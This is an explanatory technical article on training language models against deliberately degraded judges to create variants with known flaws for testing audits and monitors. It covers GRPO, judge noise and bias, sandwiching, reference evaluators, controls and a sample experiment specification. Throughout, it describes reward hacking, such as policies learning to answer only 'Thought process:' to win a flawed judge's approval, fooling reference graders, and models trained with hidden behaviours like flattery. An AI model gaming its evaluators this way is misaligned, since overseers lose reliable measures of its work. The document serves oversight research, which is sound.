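# Training models against deliberately weakened judges to test oversight methods

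## Why researchers train models against judges they know to be flawed

Developers train many language models by reward. A judge scores the model's answers, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The judge may be a person, a program that checks answers, another language model with grading instructions, or a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer). Judges make mistakes, which the policy (the model in training) can learn to exploit.

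To train a model against a degraded judge, researchers choose a weakness, build it into the judge and train a policy on the resulting scores. They keep a more accurate grader, the reference evaluator, out of the training and use it to measure what the policy actually does. Each finished model is called a variant. Because the researchers know which of the judge's mistakes the policy could learn to exploit, they can use the variants to test audits, monitors, lie detectors and other oversight methods meant to reveal or prevent bad behaviour in AI systems.

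Training models against judges with known flaws addresses a problem in the study of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that their overseers cannot grade well. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* gives the example of drafting legislation. A reviewer may skim the bill, miss a phrase with large consequences, misjudge the effects or favour a pet provision. A model trained on that reviewer's verdicts may learn to write bills that look better than they are. If an auditor then examines the model and finds nothing wrong, researchers without reliable grades cannot tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed a flaw. They therefore cannot measure how often audits miss flaws, because they don't know how many flaws there were to find.

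Researchers therefore pick a task that somebody can grade well, but keep those grades out of training. The same study uses a simplified version of CodeNames, a party game. A small language model gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses words on the board in order of their similarity to the clue, stopping at the first bad word. The true score is the number of good words guessed by then, which a complete judge calculates exactly. A "negligent" judge ignores two of the four bad words, so it overrates clues similar to them. After training with the complete judge, the model averaged 3.29 good words. After training with the negligent judge, it averaged 2.78, but that judge's scores averaged 4.22, so anyone who saw only those scores would have reported an improvement.

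### How one wrong verdict changes a model

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes several answers to the same question, the judge gives each a reward r, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

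A positive advantage makes that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

A judge might be given eight answers to a hard arithmetic problem. One is correct, one consists only of the words "Thought process:", and the other six are ordinary wrong answers. An accurate judge accepts only the correct answer, while a flawed judge also accepts the one that just says "Thought process:".

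| Answer | Number in group | Reward, accurate judge | Advantage | Reward, flawed judge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.73 |
| "Thought process:" | 1 | 0 | −0.38 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Other wrong answers | 6 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the flawed judge, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so the opener and the correct answer each get an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73. For the correct answer, that is about a third less than with an accurate judge. The problem is worse if none of the eight answers is correct. An accurate judge then gives all eight a zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question. The flawed judge still accepts the opener, which gets an advantage of 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight.

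The example resembles a real experiment. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model, using groups of eight answers, against judges that accept such strings. Early in training, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, where most of the group is accepted anyway. (Their standard deviation divides by seven instead of eight, which makes the figures slightly smaller than in the table.) The policy exploited its judge only on the hard problems, although these also came from a somewhat different mix of sources. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts. One training run in their review ended with 94% of outputs reading "Thought Process:".

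### Quality, bias and noise

A judge's score can be split into parts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum, which in simpler symbols is

J = Q + B + ε

where Q is the true quality of the answer, B is the judge's bias towards features such as length or self-praise, and ε is noise. Reward hacking then has a compact definition. It occurs when training raises the average of B while the average of Q stays level or falls:

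dE[B]/dt > 0 and dE[Q]/dt ≤ 0

Here t is training time and E is the average over the policy's answers. Because the definition concerns trends, it does not cover a policy that exploited the judge from the start and never got worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes this point about trend-based definitions and recommends examining the exploits as well as the curves.

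Some judge errors do no harm. Wahi observes that a judge that adds the same half point to every answer still ranks the answers correctly, and that GRPO removes the half point when it subtracts the group mean from each reward. An error matters for hacking when it varies with something the policy can change.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in judges that simply accept or reject answers. Either kind of error can be a false positive, where the judge accepts a bad answer, or a false negative, where it rejects a good one. Errors are random if the judge is equally likely to make them on all answers of the same true quality, whatever the question, as when one verdict in five is flipped by lottery. Systematic errors depend on some other property of the question or answer, as when a judge accepts any answer that contains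 a certain keyword.

A policy can learn to trigger a judge's systematic errors, for example by inserting a keyword the judge rewards, but it cannot influence random ones. Random error rates therefore stay constant through training, while the systematic error rate changes with the policy's behavior. In one experiment, the judge wrongly accepted answers that were nearly right, and its false positive rate climbed to almost 100% by about step 50. A judge's accuracy before training is thus a poor guide to how much damage it will do. Across the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, while false positives that the policy could trigger led to plateaus or collapse.

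### Learned flaws and taught flaws

A more direct way to obtain a model with a known flaw is to teach it the flaw by imitation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models this way, covering 14 hidden behaviours that include flattery, invented citations and a covert preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. All 56 showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

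Training against a degraded judge doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn to exploit it, because the policy has to produce the exploit by chance before the judge can reward it. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 answers from their starting model for 14 known families of trick and found 19 instances. When they trained that model without further preparation, it did not exploit the judge within 300 steps. Wang and colleagues also saw no hacking in two of the eight settings where they had given the judge a known bias. To get around this problem, Lyu and colleagues first taught the policy to produce each trick occasionally, then trained it against the judge. The trick that spread was the one with the highest exposure (how often the policy produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it).

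Researchers train models against flawed judges, rather than teaching them flaws directly, because taught flaws can look artificial. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activations of 33 models taught directly with those of the originals, using the first few words of random web text. The differences revealed the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the difference decoded to words such as "Culinary". An automated investigator with access to these differences was over 30 times better at identifying specific details than one that could only chat with the models. An audit that succeeds on such a model may therefore have detected traces of the teaching that a flaw acquired in ordinary training might not leave.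 Sheshadri and colleagues list the same concern among the limitations of their benchmark.

It is less clear how far this favours degraded judges. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, though in some cases the model then learned its flaw less well. None of the 33 models had learned its flaw from a judge, so this work doesn't show whether flaws learned that way are harder to detect. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to training examples that all share one subject. A judge that rewards a single feature on every question might well leave its own traces.

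### Sandwiching and the gold reward model

The idea of holding a better evaluator in reserve has two main origins. The first is sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The model is better at some task than one group of people and worse than a second group, the experts. The less capable group must get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' supervision. For instance, people who cannot code might supervise a programming model, or people who barely know French might supervise a translation model.

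Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a procedure in which experts take no part until the end, when they grade the result. Their first experiment, at Anthropic, relaxed this design by using existing answer keys instead of experts and not training the model. In one of the two tasks, they deliberately weakened the participants by giving them five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could consult an unreliable AI assistant. Across the two tasks, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The researchers had to exclude one of the five participants in each task for scoring too well without help, because the design only works if the overseers are weak.

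Sandwiching supplied the reserved evaluator, and work at OpenAI in the same year added training pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know how far one can optimize against an imperfect reward model before true quality suffers. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

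R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions). The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their policies could go further before the gold score turned down.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the fall in the gold score had a cause other than independent noise in the proxy. Under simple assumptions about the distributions, a proxy equal to the gold score plus such noise would waste some of the optimization, but the expected gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did. They thought the most likely cause was answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since used a gold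 model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the distance the policy may move, measured as the divergence itself.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up leaves out any gap between the gold model's labels and what people actually want. The set-up also falls short as a test of oversight. The proxies erred because they were small and had limited data, so the researchers could measure the damage but had not chosen in advance which errors the policy could exploit.

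### Five ways of weakening a judge

Researchers make that decision in experiments with degraded judges, which use five kinds of weakness. They can add noise, for example by flipping a share of the verdicts at random, which increases ε in the equation. They can also add a bias, such as a bonus for every answer that praises itself, which increases B. In both cases, the researchers specify the error themselves.

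In the other three methods, researchers cause errors indirectly by taking something away from the judge. They can limit its capability so that it cannot follow the work it grades. Even a judge larger than the policy can be too weak. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge with 7 billion parameters was fooled by a policy with 1.5 billion whose solution added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Researchers can also hide information from a capable judge, for example by showing it a claim that the software tests passed but no record of the tests. Or they can remove a criterion, so that the judge might grade style and completeness well but ignore whether the statements are true.

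These categories describe what researchers do to the judge, but two different treatments can have nearly the same effect on the policy. The CodeNames study also included a biased judge, which considered every bad word but halved its similarity estimate for two of them. Training with it gave a true score of 2.69 and a judge's score of 4.26, almost the same as with the negligent judge. The results differed once the researchers added an oversight method, in which a second model names bad words likely to be guessed too early. This fully compensated for the negligent judge's flaw, because it no longer had to look for the bad words itself, and its verdicts were right 91% of the time. The biased judge received the same kind of criticism but still misjudged the words, and its verdicts were right 72% of the time.

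## Specifying the flaw, the reference evaluator and the control models

Naming the treatment of the judge is not enough to specify a flaw, because two treatments can produce nearly the same policy. Before training, researchers need to write down which answers the judge will misgrade, on which questions and how often, and what they expect the policy to do as a result. They also have to choose a reference evaluator and the control models to compare the variant with.

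### Writing the flaw down

The specification should state what would count as failing to learn the flaw, because the conclusion can depend on the threshold researchers choose. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* measured the rise in the judge's false positive rate as a fraction of the largest rise possible. When a policy with 0.5 billion parameters trained against a judge with 7 billion, this fraction reached 0.3 after about 49 steps, but three of the four runs never reached 0.5. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing these curves could report either that the policy learned the flaw or that it failed to. The author therefore recorded a hash of the specification (a short code that changes if anyone edits the text) before each of seven stages, and listed every later deviation.

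Wang and colleagues identify onset only when there is a gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the rewarded feature is frequent among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds. For a judge that favoured a certain format, the estimated onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, so they report the whole interval along with the most common value.

### What a reference evaluator can certify

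For questions with one short answer, the usual reference is a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. This check shows whether the answer matches the key, but not whether the reasoning is valid. Egashira and colleagues chose sums of decimal numbers so they could determine the true reward exactly. On more varied mathematics, these programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a test on 500 problems in which one such program wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model grading the same problems wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

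The checker's settings strongly affect which answers it accepts. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Acceptance rates for these rewrites across four checkers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because it tolerated an error of one part in ten thousand. Xin recommends that researchers report the checker's version and configuration.

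Wrong rejections by the reference checker are a particular problem because researchers count an answer as exploitation when the judge accepts it and the checker rejects it. A correct answer that the judge rightly accepts can therefore be miscounted as an exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* examined 300 answers counted as exploits, from runs in which the policy's answer format had drifted, and found that the checker had misread 17 of them.

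For programming tasks, researchers can reward the policy with one set of tests and keep another set hidden. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, rewarded a small model for passing the original tests of a public benchmark, about three per task, and used about 105 extra tests per task as the reference. Failing a valid test shows that a program is wrong on that input, but passing every test doesn't prove the program correct. Failures also need checking. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed only 48% as wrong. The rest failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. Zhang had planned to check only a sample of 24, but decided to check every program after finding that 8 of those 24 verdicts depended on defects in the tests.

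A stronger language model can grade essays or medical advice, for which no grading program exists, but a high grade from it doesn't guarantee that the answer is good. Wang and colleagues scored answers using the same model with and without a bonus for the chosen feature. This isolates the effect of the bonus, but the model's own mistakes enter both scores and go unnoticed. Using several models helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together they were worth about two independent votes. The policy may also learn to fool the reference, as it did in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

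### Expert-annotated errors and FindTheFlaws

Experts can certify, more specifically, where an argument goes wrong and why. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) provides five datasets of long solutions with errors that people marked or checked.

| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Who checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (95 questions in mathematics and science) | GPT-4 inserted an error at a numbered step of an expert's solution | The researchers, who revised or discarded poor examples |
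| Adversarial MedQA (319 medical exam questions) | GPT-4's own mistakes, on questions chosen so that it got 80% wrong | Two clinicians per question, who reported a median of 29 minutes on each |
| CELS (452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both possible answers | Two or three experts, sentence by sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (191 science questions) | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, most of which experts then made subtler | 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates |
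| Python650 (648 programming problems) | GPT-4 inserted a bug into a working program | Test cases and two programmers per problem |

The researchers flagged items whose answers the experts could not settle. In the medical set, neither clinician chose the official answer to 97 of the 319 questions, so the researchers considered the other 222 reliable.

In the conference version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the error was. Some models were much better at the first task than the second. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed solutions but worse at identifying the error. An oversight method that rejects a bad answer for the wrong reason would pass a test that scored only verdicts, but the dataset's expert annotations of the errors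 can expose it. Expert labels also have limits. Some of the programming items were explanations that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. The best model identified the recorded fault in 40% of these and human programmers in only 26%, which suggests that the experts disagreed about what the fault was.

Researchers can run a degraded judge on these solutions before training and see which errors it misses. They can't use the labels to grade a trained policy, because it writes new answers that nobody has annotated. Annotating new answers is slow. Experts grading answers for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, needed 90 minutes on average for each one, and three rounds of review followed. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors may also differ from those a policy learns in training. As a workable compromise, experts can label a sample of the policy's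 answers so that researchers can estimate how often a model grader errs, and the model can grade the rest.

### How reference errors distort the measured flaw

Suppose that a share p of a variant's answers contains the flaw. The reference evaluator's sensitivity is the share of flawed answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the resulting relation for a model's accuracy. Applied to flaws, it is

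observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

For example, let p be 5%, the specificity 97% and the sensitivity 87%. These error rates are close to those of a real grader: in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% when it decided whether two reviewers' comments were similar. The observed rate is then

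0.05 × 0.87 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0435 + 0.0285 = 7.2%

Two in five of the flagged answers are sound. The distortion also changes direction as the flaw becomes more common:

| True rate of the flaw | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 19.8% |
| 80% | 70.2% |

If researchers know the error rates, they can solve for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

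With the figures above, this gives 0.042 / 0.84 = 5%. When the flaw is rare, a small error in the specificity changes this estimate a lot. The specificity figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 94 pairs of dissimilar comments, of which the model classified 91 correctly, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 99%. If the specificity is 99%, an observed rate of 7.2% implies a true rate of about 7%. If it is 91%, the evaluator would flag 9% of answers from a model without the flaw, so the corrected estimate is negative, which researchers conventionally report as zero. A calibration sample of that size therefore could not establish that a 5% flaw exists.

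The correction works for any value of p, but the evaluator's error rates must stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration across models relies on this assumption. The assumption is doubtful here because the purpose of the training is to change the answers. Gupta and Joshi report a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when a stronger model generated them. It is safer to label a fresh sample from each variant and each control.

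### What the controls rule out

Grading the starting policy before reinforcement learning keeps researchers from attributing to training a flaw that was already there. Zhang compared programs from before and after training that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. Of 11 wrong outputs that the weak tests kept rewarding, 9 were at least as common among these programs before training as after. Training had apparently selected existing mistakes rather than taught new ones. If researchers first fine-tune the policy to produce an exploit occasionally, as Lyu and colleagues did, the right baseline is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning.

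A control model trained by the same recipe, but with the reference evaluator as its reward, shows what the recipe can achieve with better grades. Without it, researchers might blame the judge for poor results caused by a short run or a small model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, for instance, accurate rewards detectably improved only the larger of two policies. The control also keeps researchers from assuming that inflated scores mean lost ability. In Zhang's experiment, the weak tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests did, but the two models ended only 0.20 points apart on held-out tasks.

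Researchers also need a control model trained with the undegraded judge, which has flaws of its own. Wang and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a judge that favoured certain words, and the model's score on a writing benchmark fell from 4.5 to 4.0. The control's score fell to 4.1, so the bias appears to explain little of the drop. A judge biased towards self-praise had a much clearer effect. On the medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8, the control 47.4 and the model trained with the self-praise bias 36.1.

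The last control adds random noise to the undegraded judge. It tests whether the policy got worse because of how often its judge was wrong, regardless of which answers it misjudged. Egashira and colleagues included runs with random errors as well as runs with systematic ones.

If the degraded judge is so poor that its rewards are close to random, it is worth also training a model with entirely random rewards, because even those can raise scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards noticeably improved one Qwen mathematics model on a standard benchmark but did little for a Llama model, or harmed it. Researchers disagree about why. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews explanations that include memorized benchmark questions and side effects of the training algorithm. An improvement under a bad judge therefore does not prove that the judge's verdicts carried useful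 information.

### A sample specification for a mathematics task

The hypothetical specification below takes most of its settings from Lyu and colleagues and uses five random seeds per condition. Zhang also used five and notes that an exact paired test on five runs cannot give a p-value below 0.031, so with fewer runs even a consistent difference would be hard to establish. The four trained conditions require 20 runs, or about 96 hours on one GPU at the average speed of Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

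| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Integer-answer mathematics problems that the policy solves in one or two of eight attempts |
| Starting policy | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with 2% of them replaced by the words "Thought process:" |
| Undegraded judge | xVerify-0.5B, a small model that compares an answer with the key and accepts almost no trick answers |
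| Judge's added mistake | Accepts an answer consisting only of "Thought process:" on a fixed 60% of problems, drawn at random before training |
| Expected exposure | 2% × 60% = 1.2% of answers, or about 3 of the 256 in each training step |
| Expected behaviour | The policy increasingly writes "Thought process:" in place of a solution, and its true accuracy falls |
| Reference evaluator | An answer checker, with version and settings stated; two people blindly grade 200 answers from each condition to estimate its error rates |
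| Training | 300 steps of GRPO, with 32 problems per step and 8 answers per problem; five seeds per condition |
| Measurement | Every 10 steps, two answers to each of 100 held-out problems. The exploitation rate is the share of these 200 that consist only of "Thought process:", that the judge accepts and that the reference rejects |
| Flaw learned | Exploitation rate at least 5 percentage points above its starting value at two successive measurements; the first of them is the onset |
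| Flaw not learned | No onset by step 300. The run stays in the results but does not count as a flawed model in tests of oversight methods |
| Different flaw learned | Another kind of wrong answer meets the same 5-point rule. The researchers label the variant by what it learned |
| Control 1 | The starting policy after fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning |
| Control 2 | Same recipe, with the reference evaluator as reward |
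| Control 3 | Same recipe, with the undegraded judge |
| Control 4 | Same recipe, with the undegraded judge altered to accept any answer it would have rejected with a 60% chance, drawn afresh each time |
| Record | Date and hash of this specification before the first run; every later change, with the reason |

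## Adding random noise to the judge

The simplest way to degrade a judge is to reverse some of its verdicts at random, much as Control 4 in the sample specification randomly accepts some wrong answers. A short program intercepts each verdict before it reaches the training algorithm and reverses it with a probability that the researchers choose. They can set different probabilities for reversing rejections, which produces false positives, and for reversing acceptances, which produces false negatives.

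### Choosing what to flip

Researchers also have to decide which verdicts to flip together. In a programming task, where several tests check each answer, they can flip the result of a single test or all the results for one answer. They can flip the verdicts on a whole group of answers to one question, and make a new random choice the next time the question comes up. Or they can pick a fraction of the questions before training and misgrade every answer to them. The same error then recurs on every pass through the data, so the policy may learn wrong answers to those questions, although these don't help it on other questions.

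The random draws need to be independent of the answer's content. One experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* computes the flip from a hash of the question's source, the reference answer and the policy's answer. A stock phrase that gets past the judge once on a question will then get past it every time, so the policy can exploit the error.

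### Why noise scales the learning signal

Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let a be the false positive rate and b the false negative rate. The judge accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so the expected reward is

r(1 − b) + (1 − r)a = a + (1 − a − b)r = a + J r

Statisticians call the quantity J = 1 − a − b Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. If the judge already makes random errors, the combined J is the judge's J times the J of the added flips. For example, adding flips with J = 0.7 to a judge with J = 0.9 gives J = 0.63.

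The constant a is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The difference between correct and wrong answers remains, shrunk by the factor J.

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. A correct answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1. If half the answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.45, so correct answers average 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below. With an accurate judge, both gaps would be 0.5.

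GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which noise also changes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For the same error rates and a large group, this gives:

| Share of answers that are correct | Gap, accurate judge | Gap, noisy judge | Signal that remains |
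|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 3.02 | 1.79 | 59% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 7 in 8 | 3.02 | 1.55 | 51% |

An accurate judge gives nearly uniform rewards on very hard and very easy questions, so the rewards' standard deviation σ is small and the few exceptions get a large weight. Random flips increase σ, which reduces that weight.

### The sign of J

Rad and colleagues turn this result into a prediction about the whole course of training. If p is the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly, and η is the learning rate, then in their simplified model

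dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

When J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. When J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and when J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Noise that leaves J positive therefore slows training but does not change the final result, provided that the policy sometimes answers correctly at the start. At J = 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps as it would without noise.

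Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. Over two passes through the data, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But J did not completely determine the score. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

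The standard deviation may account for some of this difference. Suppose one judge has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 60%, and a second judge has the two rates swapped. Both have a J of 0.3. If one answer in five is correct, the advantage gap is 0.82 with the first judge and 0.63 with the second, because false positives add more variation when most answers are wrong.

### Four ways to flip 10% of verdicts

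Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared ways of grouping the flips. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, with three tests per problem and 16 answers per group. The reward was the share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for an answer without a code block. The noise did not affect the penalty. They graded the finished models on 90 other problems with the unaltered tests.

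| What a 10% chance applied to | Final score, Qwen3 8B (runs) | Final score, GLM4 9B (runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| One test result for one answer | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |
| All test results for one answer | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All test results for the whole group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |

All four kinds of noise have the same J, 0.8, but flips shared by the group did less damage. The size of the difference is uncertain because most cells have only one or two runs, but there is a mathematical reason to expect a difference. Flipping a whole group exactly negates every advantage, as long as no answer has incurred the penalty. With flip probability f, the average advantage is then (1 − 2f) times the clean one, so at 10% the policy keeps 80% of the signal.

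Flipping answers one at a time also inflates the standard deviation. When 15 of 16 answers are correct, only about 54% of the signal remains under the formula J/σ. When all 16 are correct, a whole-group flip marks them all wrong, which teaches the policy nothing. Individual flips at 10% would mark at least one correct answer wrong in 81% of such groups and make the policy less likely to repeat it.

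Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. The average of two late evaluations was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. The 95% interval for the change at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the title's claim that an imperfect verifier is good enough needs some caution even at this noise level. At 50%, where J is zero, the average was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, and the four runs differed widely.

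Their whole-group method cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. When they set separate rates, they made one draw for each kind of error and applied both to the whole group. If only one draw produces an error, every answer gets the same reward and the policy learns nothing, whichever draw it was. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the learning signal essentially unchanged. Comparing the two kinds of error requires a separate draw for each answer.

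### Why the results disagree

Gupta and Joshi review a study by Lv and colleagues in which a model learned well under even heavier noise. The researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, leaving a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard benchmark, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. It did not learn at 50%, so the gain at 40% is unlikely to have come merely from training with any rewards, however inaccurate, which is a real concern with Qwen models. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

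The choice of model matters, but Llama-3.1-8B does not always fail under noise. Plesner and colleagues trained the same model with whole-group flips on their programming problems. Its best scores ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 across the noise rates they tried, against 0.658 without noise. With or without noise, it lost much of its improvement by the end of training. Lv and colleagues used mathematics, tied the flips to questions and trained with PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of a group average. Any of these differences could have contributed to the collapse.

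The training set-up explains some other large losses. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length and no clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points. The runs also included a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. Noise shrinks the reward signal but not the penalty. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a J of 0.7 has the same effect as making the penalty 1/0.7 ≈ 1.4 times as strong. The policy then settles closer to its starting point, and longer training alone may not close the gap. Plesner and colleagues used clipping and no KL penalty, which may partly explain why their losses were small.

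Even without a penalty, a training run of fixed length can end before the policy has caught up. In Rad and colleagues' model, the remaining error eventually falls as 1/t² if the judge makes no false negatives, but only as 1/t if it makes some.

Noise can also damage abilities that the training did not target. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, training Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics with noisy rewards lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%. Training with clean rewards lowered neither score. This damage goes well beyond slower learning, and the theory of J does not predict it.

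### Correcting for known noise

Researchers who know both error rates can undo the noise on average. The same study replaces each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with (v − a)/J, where a is the false positive rate and J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. At 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an acceptance becomes 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a rejection becomes −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.

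Using these corrected values as rewards in standard GRPO makes no difference, because converting rewards into advantages cancels any shift or scaling applied to all of them. The researchers therefore skipped that step and weighted the updates directly by the corrected values. They also tried a method that needs only the false negative rate, b. It gives accepted answers a weight of b and rejected ones b − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. On average, correct answers get a weight of zero and wrong answers get −J, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers.

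Both corrections helped even when the errors were not purely random. In one test, the judge accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. A small Qwen mathematics model averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training and 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. With the two corrections, it averaged 31.2% and 31.9%.

Gupta and Joshi report that the correction based on false negatives failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rate. Nobody in their survey had tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. For work with degraded judges, a corrected run is mostly useful for checking whether the random flips weakened the uncorrected model. They probably did if the corrected run recovers the clean control's score.

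### Noise as a control

Random noise is a poor way to produce a model with a known flaw. While J is positive, all kinds of wrong answers have the same expected reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to favor one kind, unlike with the systematic errors in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Rad and colleagues' equations predict that the remaining wrong answers will spread evenly across the available kinds.

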